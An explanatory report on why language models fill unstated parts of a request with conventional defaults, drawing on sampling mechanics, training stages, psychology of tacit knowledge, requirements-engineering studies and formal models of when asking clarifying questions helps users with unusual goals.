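# Why language models default to typical answers when the user's intent is tacit or only partly stated

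## What does it mean for a model to fall back on the typical answer?

A request to a language model seldom specifies everything the result needs, so the model has to fill in the rest. It tends to choose conventional options, such as the usual page layout, plot or software library. This saves a lot of typing for people who wanted those options, but others get a competent result that isn't quite what they wanted.

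Suppose a potter asks an assistant for "a website for my studio". She sells only in person and doesn't want to ship her work. She wants people to visit the studio, pick up the bowls and talk to her, but her message mentions none of this. The model builds a working online shop with prices, a cart and a checkout, and puts the studio's address in small type at the foot of the page.

The potter is an invented example, used here to define four terms. Her message is an *underspecified request* because several different results would satisfy its wording, but she would not accept them all. Her *tacit intent* is the part of what she wants that she has not stated. An *unusual goal* is one that few people making the same request would share. Hers is unusual if we suppose that most studio owners who send those five words want to sell online. The term is not a judgement, and her goal may be the most common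 one among sellers at a village craft fair. The cart is a *default*, the choice a model makes on a point the request leaves open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, uses "default" in much the same sense, for the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has specified a preference.

Even a careful, detailed prompt leaves many choices to the model. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the writer Ted Chiang estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices and that a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred of them. The program has to make the rest. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes a developer who gives a trip adviser detailed instructions on the task, the tone and how to handle ambiguous questions, but doesn't specify whether it should warn about the weather or remind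 travellers that they need a visa.

Users could state some of their tacit intent immediately if asked. The potter, for example, could say that she doesn't sell online. Other intent is harder to draw out by asking. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith say that a helpful answer has to respect, among other things, a user's "background desiderata", which are standards the user might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals. Their example is a programmer who expects the model to stay in the programming language already in use. The potter may have standards like this for how her site should feel but be unable to put them into words.

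### Typical of the text, typical of the people

"Typical" can mean two easily confused things here. An answer is *typical in text* if it is frequent in the writing or code a model was trained on, and *typical among users* if it is what most people making the request would want. The two often coincide because people write about what they want, but they can differ.

Software versions are a clear case. Programmers borrow ready-made code from libraries, whose maintainers keep publishing new versions that close security holes and change how the code works. A model that writes a program using a library often picks the version too. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a task that needs a Python library called cryptography. A model wrote plausible code but specified version 41.0.3, which installs without errors and has seven publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.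 Hardly anyone who asks for code wants that. But the model takes the version number from its training data and has no live database of vulnerabilities to check it against. A release that is several years old appears in many tutorials, forum answers and project files, while last month's release appears in almost none. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) makes a similar point about individual functions. Training code mixes current functions with ones that maintainers have since marked for retirement, so a model may go on recommending the old ones. Some users explicitly ask for something current. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) quotes one who wants "the best and latest python library" for a job.

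Heavy exposure to an older pattern can cause this problem, as can a shortage of data about new things. *DSL-Bench* (2026), which concerns specialised programming languages, separates the two causes. SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, has a different syntax from its predecessor, and models often write fragments in the older style. Ample exposure to the old syntax can make a model more likely to write it than the new one, and training on more text in the old syntax would make this worse.

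What is typical in text also depends on who wrote it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that authors in the United States and other developed countries produce a disproportionate share of training data, which tilts a model's output towards their topics and perspectives. A person elsewhere can want something that is ordinary where they live but far from typical in text.

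Models fall back on the typical answer partly because of habits learned from documents and partly because companies tell them to guess what users want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs the assistant to assume, when an instruction is ambiguous, that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and not to bother them with trivial questions. The assistant must drop that assumption if it conflicts with anything the user states or implies. The average human being is only a rough guide, though, because people who want a pottery website differ somewhat from people in general.

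The potter cannot tell which of the two explains the shopping cart on her page. Perhaps most people who send her message want a shop, and the model has learned this. Or perhaps web pages about small studios tend to have carts on them. The difference doesn't matter to her, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. In the first case, the model is right about what most people want and lacks information about her. In the second, it may also be wrong about what most people want.

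### Common and unusual goals, stated or not

Whether a default does harm depends on how common the user's goal is and how much of it the user has stated. No request covers everything, so "fully stated" here means stated on the points that matter. Consider two potters, one who sells online and one who does not. Each may or may not state their goal fully, which gives four combinations.

| | Fully stated | Partly stated |
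|---|---|---|
| **Common goal (sell online)** | "A website for my studio, with a shop." The wording and the default agree. | "A website for my studio." The default supplies the shop she wanted. |
| **Unusual goal (visits only)** | "A website for my studio. No shop, I want people to visit." The wording rules the default out. | "A website for my studio." The default supplies a shop she did not want. |

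The typical answer meets a common goal even when the user doesn't state it. To get an answer that meets an unusual goal, the user has to state the goal, and the model has to give the user's wording more weight than what is typical. If the user only partly states an unusual goal, neither the default nor the wording is enough to ensure that the answer meets it.

It is also hard in a stricter sense, because both entries in the right-hand column contain the same message. A model's output depends on the text it is given, so if that message is all it has, both potters get the same odds of each possible website. No amount of skill in reading those five words can tell the potters apart. The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier conversation, a question, or a stray remark. If the potter had added that she loves it when people see where the pots are made, a human designer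 might have reconsidered including the cart. That remark would still state her intent only in part, but it would help, and there are many degrees of partial statement between silence and an instruction.

The failure is also hard to notice, because the code runs without errors and the page looks professional. The potter may sense that something is off without being able to name it, or she may conclude that this is what websites are like.

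### What it is not

Three other faults can look similar to the user. One is excessive literalism. Askell and Carlsmith want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally", and their example of the literal error is a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and gets only one, when several options would have been more useful. OpenAI gives a harsher example of a misread task, in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. A literal reading of the potter's message might have produced a bare page with the studio's name on it. The shop goes well beyond her wording because the model filled in somebody else's intention.

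Falling back on the typical answer is also different from being unable to give another one. A site without a cart is easier to build than a site with one, and the model would build it if she asked. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), a guide to getting better-looking web pages out of its Claude models, makes the point that models can often do more than they show by default. Without guidance, they use the Inter typeface and purple gradients on white, but the results improve at once when they are told to avoid Inter. A rough test, then, is to state the missing wish and see whether the model meets it. The programmer who asks for the latest version of a library has stated the wish plainly, but a model that has only its memory to draw on cannot meet it if that version came out after its training ended.

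Ignoring a clear instruction is different from falling back on a typical answer. If the potter writes "no online sales" and the model adds a shopping cart anyway, it has failed to follow instructions. The cause may be much the same, though. *DSL-Bench* suggests that general prompting may have limited power over expectations that training has fixed in a model. Such expectations would produce a wrong default when the user is silent and a disobeyed instruction when she is not. The distinction matters because a user can try to correct a wrong default by stating her preference, whereas a user whose instruction was ignored has already done that.

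It is harder to say whether a wrong default is also a failure of *intent alignment*. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, and a system can try and still guess wrong.

### How a model arrives at a default

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77. The probability of a longer sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has about a 34 per cent chance (0.44 × 0.77).

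A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the program squares each probability before rescaling, so "all" rises from 44 to about 58 per cent while "that" falls from 8 to about 2. The ranking stays the same, but the program picks the most likely word more often.

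The same loop produces a website, many thousands of tokens long. At some point a token commits the page, or a written plan for it if the model plans first, to selling things, and everything after that follows from this choice. The program doesn't need a separate step to decide whether the potter wants a shop. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five of the possible continuations of her message lead to a shop. Ten fresh attempts would then produce about eight shops, while a program that always took the likelier branch would produce a shop all ten times.

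The user's wording changes these odds because each probability is conditional on the text so far. But ruling out an option only shifts its probability to the remaining ones, and the next most conventional option may become the most likely. Anthropic found that its model, when told to avoid the usual typefaces, tended to choose another common one, Space Grotesk.

The odds come from training, which developers carry out in stages. In the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a *base model*, which continues documents and has not been trained specifically to answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which would be a sensible way to continue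 a list of exercises.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect many requests with example answers, and the model learns to predict each answer, token by token, given the request. This teaches it the form of a reply, and it can also learn the choices that the example writers made where the requests left something open.

*Preference tuning* works on whole answers. The model produces two answers to a request, and a person or another model picks the better one. Developers usually use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score that in effect predicts how much the judges would like the answer. They then adjust the main model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.) Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human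 Feedback*, calls the score "at best a proxy objective", so developers also limit how far the model moves from its starting point, to keep it from learning answers that score well only because of quirks in the scoring. Preference tuning can cause mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one or a few when many would be valid.

Many current models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A program cannot check whether a website suits a potter who has not told anyone what she wants, so judges have to decide, and a judge who did not write the request has only its wording to go by. Such a judge may well read her five words, compare two finished pages, and find the page with the shop more complete.

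## Why do people leave out part of what they want?

The potter who asked for "a website for my studio" may have left out that she doesn't sell online because it seemed too obvious, and how the page should feel because she couldn't put it into words. She may have no opinion about showing prices until she sees a page that shows them. She may also never have considered that a site that counts its visitors can need a privacy notice.

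If asked about prices, she might make up an answer on the spot. She cannot raise the privacy notice herself, so someone who knows about such notices has to. *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) bases its critique of AI assistants on goals that are half-formed or hard to express, but psychologists and philosophers were studying these gaps long before language models existed.

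### What seems too obvious to mention

People who talk to each other rely on *common ground*, the knowledge that both have and that each believes the other has. If a potter and her web designer both know that bowls break in the post, but neither realises that the other knows, neither can safely leave it unsaid. *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, 1981) traces common ground to three sources: what both people can see around them, what they have already said to each other, and the communities they both belong to. A designer standing in the potter's studio can draw on all three, but someone who receives five words from a stranger can do little more than guess what kind of person would send them.

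When people share common ground, leaving out what the listener already knows is a form of politeness. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice proposed that people who cooperate in a conversation follow a maxim of quantity, which is to say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. Similarly, if a mechanic needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six. When a speaker states the obvious, the listener looks for a reason. For example, a customer who tells a baker that the cake must be edible implies that the last one was not.

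The speaker therefore has to judge what the listener already knows, and people tend to judge this badly. For her 1990 Stanford doctoral thesis, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected the listeners to name about half of the songs. The listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5 per cent. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, so they find it hard to imagine how the taps sound without it.

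Tapping removes the words and the melody, so Newton's success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary requests fail. But the tappers' overconfidence also appears in writing. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had students send each other sarcastic and serious remarks, some by e-mail and some by voice. The senders expected recipients to tell which was which about 78 per cent of the time in either medium. Recipients were right 73 per cent of the time by voice but only 56 per cent by e-mail, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The senders could hear their tone of voice in their heads as they typed, much as the tappers could hear the tune.

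### What people know but cannot say

People leave some of what they know out of a request because they have no words for it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed at the start of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi argued that we rely on the details of a face to attend to the whole, and that we know those details only through what they contribute to it. He supported this with an experiment in which psychologists showed people a long series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants began to react to those syllables before the shock came, but when questioned they could not say which ones they were.

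Polanyi granted that the right materials let people communicate more than they otherwise could, but he argued that they still know things they can't explain. For example, a witness can assemble a fair likeness of a face from a police collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But she knew the face before she saw the pictures, and she still can't explain how she matches a remembered nose to a printed one. Similarly, the potter may be able to say little when asked to describe the right page, but she might point to it straight away among ten others.

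The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the word "tacit" covered too much, so in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, because they keep it secret, misjudge what the other person needs, or don't realise that it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle or centre clay on a wheel. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires and keeps it by living in that community. Cycling through city traffic takes collective knowledge as well as somatic, because the unwritten rules about who gives way differ from place to place and change over time.

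How much of a request a listener could recover depends partly on which kind of knowledge is left unstated. The fact that the potter doesn't ship her bowls is relational knowledge, and one good question would bring it out. What counts as welcoming or pushy in her town is closer to collective knowledge. She could give examples for an hour without arriving at a rule that an outsider could apply to a new page.

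People may even be wrong about why they like what they like. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a stall at which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. From left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the shoppers chose them, so position mattered a good deal. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent, with Tide as the expected answer. Word pairs of this kind doubled the frequency of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs and explained instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes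 of their choices and report whatever cause seems plausible.

The main objection is that the experiments set an unfair test. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) replied that the researchers could see an effect only by comparing many people, whereas each participant had been through the experiment once, under one set of conditions. A shopper may also have been right about her own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that people may have held off on the earlier pairs in the hope of something better, as shoppers do. Someone who did this and then found that the last pair felt finest could truthfully explain her choice without mentioning position. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) drew the more limited conclusion that people report fairly well on what they are attending to at the time, and much less well when asked afterwards to explain why they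 did something.

The potter's reaction to a page is therefore better evidence of what she wants than her explanation of that reaction. If she says a draft is wrong, it is wrong for her, but she may be mistaken in blaming the colour. A designer who changes only the colour may find that she rejects the new draft too.

### Preferences that form along the way

Sometimes people don't state a preference because they haven't formed one. In *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) offered one group a choice between two Minolta cameras priced at about $170 and $240, and the group split evenly. When a second group could also choose a $470 model, 57 per cent took the $240 camera and 22 per cent took the cheapest. If people had arrived with fixed rankings, adding a third camera could not have increased the $240 camera's share. Its share rose, apparently because it had become a compromise.

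How a question is asked can also change the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between paired bets and, separately, to put a price on each bet. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the other a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Slovic's review, *The Construction of Preference* (1995), concludes that people often work out what they prefer while they are answering, using whatever the question makes prominent.

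These experiments used closely matched options that the participants had no strong reason to rank beforehand. Someone who hates coriander already has that preference before sitting down to eat, and the potter presumably knew for years that she wanted visitors. But a website also involves hundreds of smaller choices between closely matched options, such as whether to put prices beside the photographs. An unformed preference about one of these is not strictly tacit intent, because there is nothing yet to put into words. The first draft can therefore influence what she ends up wanting.

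### What analysts miss when they interview customers

*Requirements engineering* is the part of software development in which people work out what a system should do, and its practitioners have encountered all of these gaps. Usually an analyst interviews a customer and writes down requirements for programmers to follow. In this field, "tacit knowledge" has a broader meaning than Polanyi's and includes anything relevant that a customer knows but, for whatever reason, doesn't pass on.

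Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues developed a framework for tacit knowledge in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*. It borrows from Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Rumsfeld left out a fourth class, the *unknown known*, which is something the customer knows and the analyst doesn't suspect. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) apply the four classes to their own interviews in *Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews*, the source of the examples below.

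| Class | What the customer and the analyst know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The customer says it and the analyst understands it. | A phone app should show a room with its walls in a new colour. |
| Known unknown | The customer hasn't said it, but the analyst suspects that the customer knows it. | A public administrator must have some current process for monitoring European projects. |
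| Unknown known | The customer knows it, and the analyst has no idea that it exists. | An art historian's picture archives are mostly on paper. |
| Unknown unknown | Neither of them knows it. | A new kind of lift may need safety certification. |

Things that seem too obvious to say, or that the customer cannot express, are unknown knowns. Ferrari and colleagues classify needs that are still vague to the customer as unknown unknowns, along with matters that neither side has thought of. *Unknown knowns*, the summary of a panel on the subject, adds that customers sometimes withhold knowledge deliberately because they see an advantage in it. A student who asks a model for an essay might likewise withhold the fact that it is homework.

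Ferrari and colleagues simulated 34 interviews in which eleven specialists in fields such as medicine, agronomy and art history, and seven software engineers, talked freely about their ideas for new systems. Ferrari played the analyst every time. He took notes, recorded the conversations and marked whatever seemed ambiguous, which gave the team 232 fragments of speech to classify.

In their account, the analyst first tries to give the customer's words a meaning, then checks whether that meaning fits what he already believes about the goals of the system, the other requirements, the field and what software can do. If either step fails, he notices and asks. The customer with the wall-painting app said that it should change the colour "taking light into account", which the analyst could not understand. The customer meant that the app should preserve the shading on the wall. The art historian's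 analyst asked which of two digital formats the pictures were in, and learned that no digital archive existed. The historian had not thought this relevant.

Such questions also revealed goals that were not yet settled. A physician wanted software to help family doctors identify skin diseases, and he and the analyst agreed that its purpose was to prevent needless visits to the dermatologist. Later he complained that family doctors also prescribed the wrong drugs, and the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said that the number of visits was not the main point, and that the software should above all help doctors recognise when a condition might be severe.

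Clearing up the ambiguities that the analyst noticed revealed new knowledge in more than nine cases out of ten. With the software engineers, most of this knowledge concerned requirements (59 per cent), while with the other specialists most of it concerned their field (61 per cent). These numbers are only descriptive. Ferrari and colleagues say that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study, and the people who devised the categories also sorted the fragments into them.

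The more worrying ambiguities are the ones the analyst doesn't notice. One customer wanted an automatic baby swing and said that her daughter relaxed when she felt "novelty in the movement". The analyst took this to mean changes of speed, which made sense, so he didn't ask. He learned that she meant changes of direction only much later, when she described the controls. Listeners have no reason to question a wrong reading that fits everything they believe. Ferrari and colleagues put such cases at 7 per cent of the ambiguities with the specialists and 1 per cent with the engineers, but they could count only those that a later remark exposed. *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018) reports that people who went back over interviews found a considerable number of ambiguities that nobody had noticed during the conversation.

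More talk doesn't always help, because the customer may not think of the missing fact during an interview. Sutcliffe and Sawyer's *Requirements elicitation* therefore reviews interviews alongside scenarios, prototypes and other techniques, and sorts them by how much each side already knows about the requirements. Developers can also watch people work. *Knowns and unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) combined nine interviews with more than 80 hours of observation in the maritime industry, and concluded that observation is costly but uncovers information that developers need and would otherwise lack.

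### Does it help to know less?

If analysts ask only when something fails to fit, those who know a field well may ask too little, because they can make sense of almost anything a customer says about it. Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, came to this view after he did better than he expected at writing specifications in two fields he knew little about. Berry, Niknafs and Mehrotra (2012) argue in *Importance of Ignorance* that every team of analysts needs at least one person who is good with computing and language but ignorant of the field, and at least one expert from the client. The ignorant member asks about things the experts have stopped noticing, and the experts supply the answers. At a NATO conference on software in 1969, a speaker named Burkinshaw had already recommended having an "intelligent ignoramus" look for holes in the documentation, though he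 regretted that intelligent people don't stay ignorant for long.

Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested the rule with 40 teams of three. They chose word processors that mix right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew or Persian with left-to-right ones, because some computing students knew the subject well and others hardly at all. Ten teams had no members ignorant of the subject, ten had one, ten had two and ten had three. Each team had half an hour to list ideas for requirements. Judges then rated whether each idea was relevant, feasible or innovative, without knowing which team had produced it.

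The mix of ignorant and knowledgeable members had no statistically significant effect on the number of ideas of any kind. The mixed teams, which the rule favours, had the fewest ideas on average. Teams with one ignorant member had 16.5 and teams with two had 18.3, compared with 23.5 for fully knowledgeable teams and 31.9 for fully ignorant ones. It is hard to credit even that last figure to ignorance, because the fully ignorant teams consisted entirely of computer science students, while the fully knowledgeable teams averaged one per team, and computing education did have a significant effect. Niknafs and Berry nevertheless find "some support" for the value of a mixed team. Berry also describes a session at a software company with four of its experts and four outsiders from the university. The experts said that it produced ideas they would not have had themselves, but there was no comparison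 group.

Brainstorming is an odd test of the rule because there is no customer to ask. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo used interviews in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*. Fourteen master's students each had about 30 minutes to question one of two people who played the customer, and then wrote a report. They did this for familiar subjects, such as university enrolment, and unfamiliar ones, such as share trading. The researchers had listed the elements of each problem in advance and counted how many appeared in the report. Neither of the experiment's two rounds by itself showed a significant effect of knowledge. When the researchers analysed both rounds together, the students captured 7.3 percentage points more of the list when they knew the subject. The choice of customer made a much larger difference of 26.7 points.

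This result counts against Berry, but the interviews on familiar subjects were also shorter, at about 24 minutes compared with 30. Aranda and colleagues take this as some evidence that knowledgeable analysts infer part of what the customer wants without asking, and they cite a survey by McAllister in which customers complained about this. On a standard problem, such inferences are mostly right and save time. Students know how enrolment works, for example, and could guess much of what belongs on a list of its elements. Neither experiment varied how unusual the customer's needs were, though Berry's argument should matter most when needs are unusual. His rule therefore lacks experimental support as general advice about staffing, but the more specific worry behind it remains open. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) lists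 the tendency to probe only what they already understand among the known biases of human interviewers.

### When the listener's assumptions don't fit

People can leave things unsaid, as Gervasi and colleagues put it, "provided they all share a common understanding of whatever is not made explicit". Whatever the speaker's reason for leaving something out, the listener usually shares that understanding when the goal is typical. When the goal is unusual, the listener often doesn't, and so can't rely on assumptions to fill in the missing part.

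People with unusual goals may not realise how much more they need to say. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused estimated that most other students would make the same choice they had. If the potter supposes that most studios sell the way hers does, she has no reason to mention it, and following Grice's maxim would mean leaving it out.

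The potter also has more trouble finding the right words. Someone with common tastes can use a stock phrase or name a well-known site, but there may be no stock phrase for what she wants. If she waits to see a draft before deciding what she likes, the draft will probably show her the conventional options. She also has to know about more of the choices. A studio owner who wants a shop doesn't need to know that including one is a choice, but the potter has to know this before she can choose differently.

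A listener who shares the speaker's surroundings could fill in some of what she leaves unsaid. A neighbour who builds websites knows how the potters nearby sell their work and might omit the shopping cart without asking. A model has mostly text to draw on, and Breaux and Singhal (2026) argue in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* that needs people never speak or write down are unlikely to appear in training data. They don't measure this, but it follows from how common ground works, because members of a small community have the least reason to write down what they all take for granted. A model may therefore know the community's habits mainly through the accounts of people who had to have them explained.

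## When is the typical guess right, and who loses by it?

Suppose that four in five people who ask for "a website for my studio" want an online shop, and that an assistant has only those words to go by. If it always builds a shop, it satisfies 80 per cent of them. If it instead left the shop out of one site in five, to match how preferences divide, it would have to choose those sites at random and would satisfy only 68 per cent: the 64 per cent who want a shop and get one (0.8 × 0.8) and the 4 per cent who don't want one and don't get one (0.2 × 0.2). Always guessing the most likely preference therefore satisfies the most people, but everyone who doesn't want a shop gets one.

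This holds only if every wrong guess does equal harm. If an unwanted shop were five times as bad as a missing one, always building it would do an average harm of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and never building it would do an average harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The assistant should then leave the shop out, even though most people want it.

The assistant could also ask, but answering takes the user effort. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the expected improvement in the result. This is the difference between the best result the assistant could expect to produce after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, and the best it could expect to produce now. A question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. If someone requests a picture of a family at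 breakfast, for example, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table, and the wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines a similar choice in American workplace pensions: when an employer should enrol staff automatically and when it should make everyone choose. Making everyone choose is best when people tend to put the decision off and their savings preferences differ widely. Poor financial knowledge favours automatic enrolment. The potter's unusual goal is likewise a reason to ask her about selling online, but a question about privacy notices would be less useful if she has never heard of them.

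### One question about ten preferences

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model this trade-off mathematically in *When to Ask a Question*. A user makes a request that leaves *n* yes-or-no preferences open. Each user belongs to one of two clusters, one that starts with "no" on every preference and one that starts with "yes". Each member's preferences then flip independently with probability *p*, which is less than one half, so members of a cluster are similar but not identical.

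The assistant is given the sizes of the clusters and the value of *p*, but not the user's cluster. It can't ask the user directly which cluster they belong to, because the clusters may have no names or the user may not want to say. It asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the rest. If *B* of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility, a numerical measure of satisfaction, is *n* − *k* − *B*. Answering a question lowers utility by as much as one correct choice raises it, so a question can increase utility overall only by improving the assistant's guesses about the other preferences.

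The following example uses their model with numbers invented for this report. A studio website involves ten choices, 80 per cent of users belong to the majority cluster, and *p* is 0.1.

If the assistant asks nothing, it gives the majority's answer ten times. A majority user agrees with each answer with probability 0.9, so the expected number of matches is 10 × 0.9 = 9. For a minority user, it is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The average across all users is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4.

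Now suppose the assistant asks one question. Of all users, 72 per cent belong to the majority and give the majority's answer (0.8 × 0.9), while 2 per cent belong to the minority but give the majority's answer (0.2 × 0.1), so someone who gives that answer is almost certainly in the majority. Another 18 per cent of users belong to the minority and give the minority's answer (0.2 × 0.9), while 8 per cent belong to the majority but give the minority's answer (0.8 × 0.1), so someone who gives that answer is probably in the minority. In both cases, the assistant should fill in the other nine choices to match the group whose answer the user gave.

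A majority user has a 0.9 chance of giving the majority's answer and then expects 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 matches among the remaining nine choices. The user's answer has a 0.1 chance of misleading the assistant, and the user then expects 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 matches. The user therefore expects 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.38 matches overall. The calculation for a minority user is the same.

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
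|---|---|---|---|
| **No questions** | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| **One question** | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

When the assistant asks the question, each minority user gains 6.38 and each majority user loses 1.62. There are four majority users for every minority user, so their combined loss of 6.48 slightly exceeds the gain. Asking lowers the average by only 0.02, but an assistant that maximises the average will therefore not ask.

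Small changes to the numbers reverse this decision. Asking the question raises the average if the majority is smaller than 79.75 per cent, or if answering counts as a loss of 0.3 of a correct choice instead of a whole one. In the second case, every user's expected score is 8.08. But if the majority is larger than 90 per cent, one question is useless, because even a minority answer is more likely to come from a majority user with one unusual taste.

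The minority user does so badly because the preferences are correlated. In the example, 74 per cent of users hold the majority's view on any given choice. If the ten choices were unrelated, the average would still be 7.4 matches, but the wrong guesses would be spread across all users and hardly anyone would get just one match. Asking a user about one choice would also reveal nothing about the others. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes errors that fall on the same user, where someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong on all three.

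### When inequality counts

Park and colleagues find that when the two clusters are equal in size, asking one question is best if preferences rarely flip. If *p* is close to one half, asking none is best, because one answer barely helps predict the other preferences. When one cluster contains 90 per cent of users and only three or six preferences are open, the assistant should ask nothing, whatever *p* is. With thirty open preferences, each answer informs more guesses, so asking one or even two questions can be worthwhile.

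These results come from maximising average utility. To account for inequality, Park and colleagues replace each user's utility *U* with *U*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) before averaging. When γ is zero, this is the ordinary average. As γ grows, badly served users count for more. The assistant may then hedge by making some choices to suit each cluster, whereas maximising the ordinary average would lead it to make every choice to suit the more likely one.

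If preferences rarely flip, a moderate concern for inequality also leads the assistant to ask more questions. With an extreme concern, it goes back to asking none. If it guesses anything, some user with a rare combination of tastes may find every guess wrong and end up with zero. Asking about everything also leaves every user with *n* − *n* = 0.

An assistant can produce only as many different results as there are different sets of answers to its questions, so if it asks nothing, everyone gets the same result. As concern for inequality grows, variety can therefore rise at first and then fall as the assistant stops asking questions, which means a fairer policy doesn't always produce more varied results.

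Park and colleagues also tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as "yes" and the other eight as "no", and set the penalty for each question at 0.3. Average utility was highest with four questions, but stopping at four favoured people with majority tastes. The best number of questions rose to nine when γ was 5 and to all ten when γ was 10.

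The last of these findings is hard to generalise. Everyone has exactly two favourites, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "no" ten times would be wrong twice for each person. That would give everyone a utility of 8, whereas asking ten questions gives everyone 7. The exercise better supports the more modest point that the best number of questions on average can be too low for people with unusual tastes.

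### Users who settle for the default

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models a user who decides how much to tell the AI, whereas in Park's model the assistant decides how much to ask. The paper represents a preference, such as the ideal length of an abstract or the political leaning of an article, as a point on a line. Preferences follow a normal distribution that is available to the AI.

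The user describes her preference with some noise, and the AI's output is a weighted average of her description and the population's mean. The weight on her description is *V*/(*V* + *N*), where *V* is the variance of preferences in the population and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the output is on average halfway between what she wants and the mean. Being more precise takes more effort, and perfect precision would take an infinite amount, so she weighs the effort against the squared distance between the output and her preference. She can also do the task herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

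People with common preferences accept the default without explaining what they want, those with more unusual preferences explain, and those with the most unusual preferences may work without the AI. In one of the simulations by Castro and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of users took the default. The combined burden of effort and mismatch rises with how unusual someone's preferences are, but the mismatch alone is greatest for people with moderately unusual preferences, because the default is just good enough for them to accept. Since they don't explain what they wanted, a company studying its users' messages would have trouble distinguishing them from people who got it.

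The model assumes that users know what they want, can express it with some effort, and could do the task without help. The potter meets none of these conditions fully. She can't put some of what she wants into words however hard she tries, and if she can't build a website, she can hardly do the task alone. In the model, the harder it is for people to express what they want and to work without help, the more closely their work follows the default.

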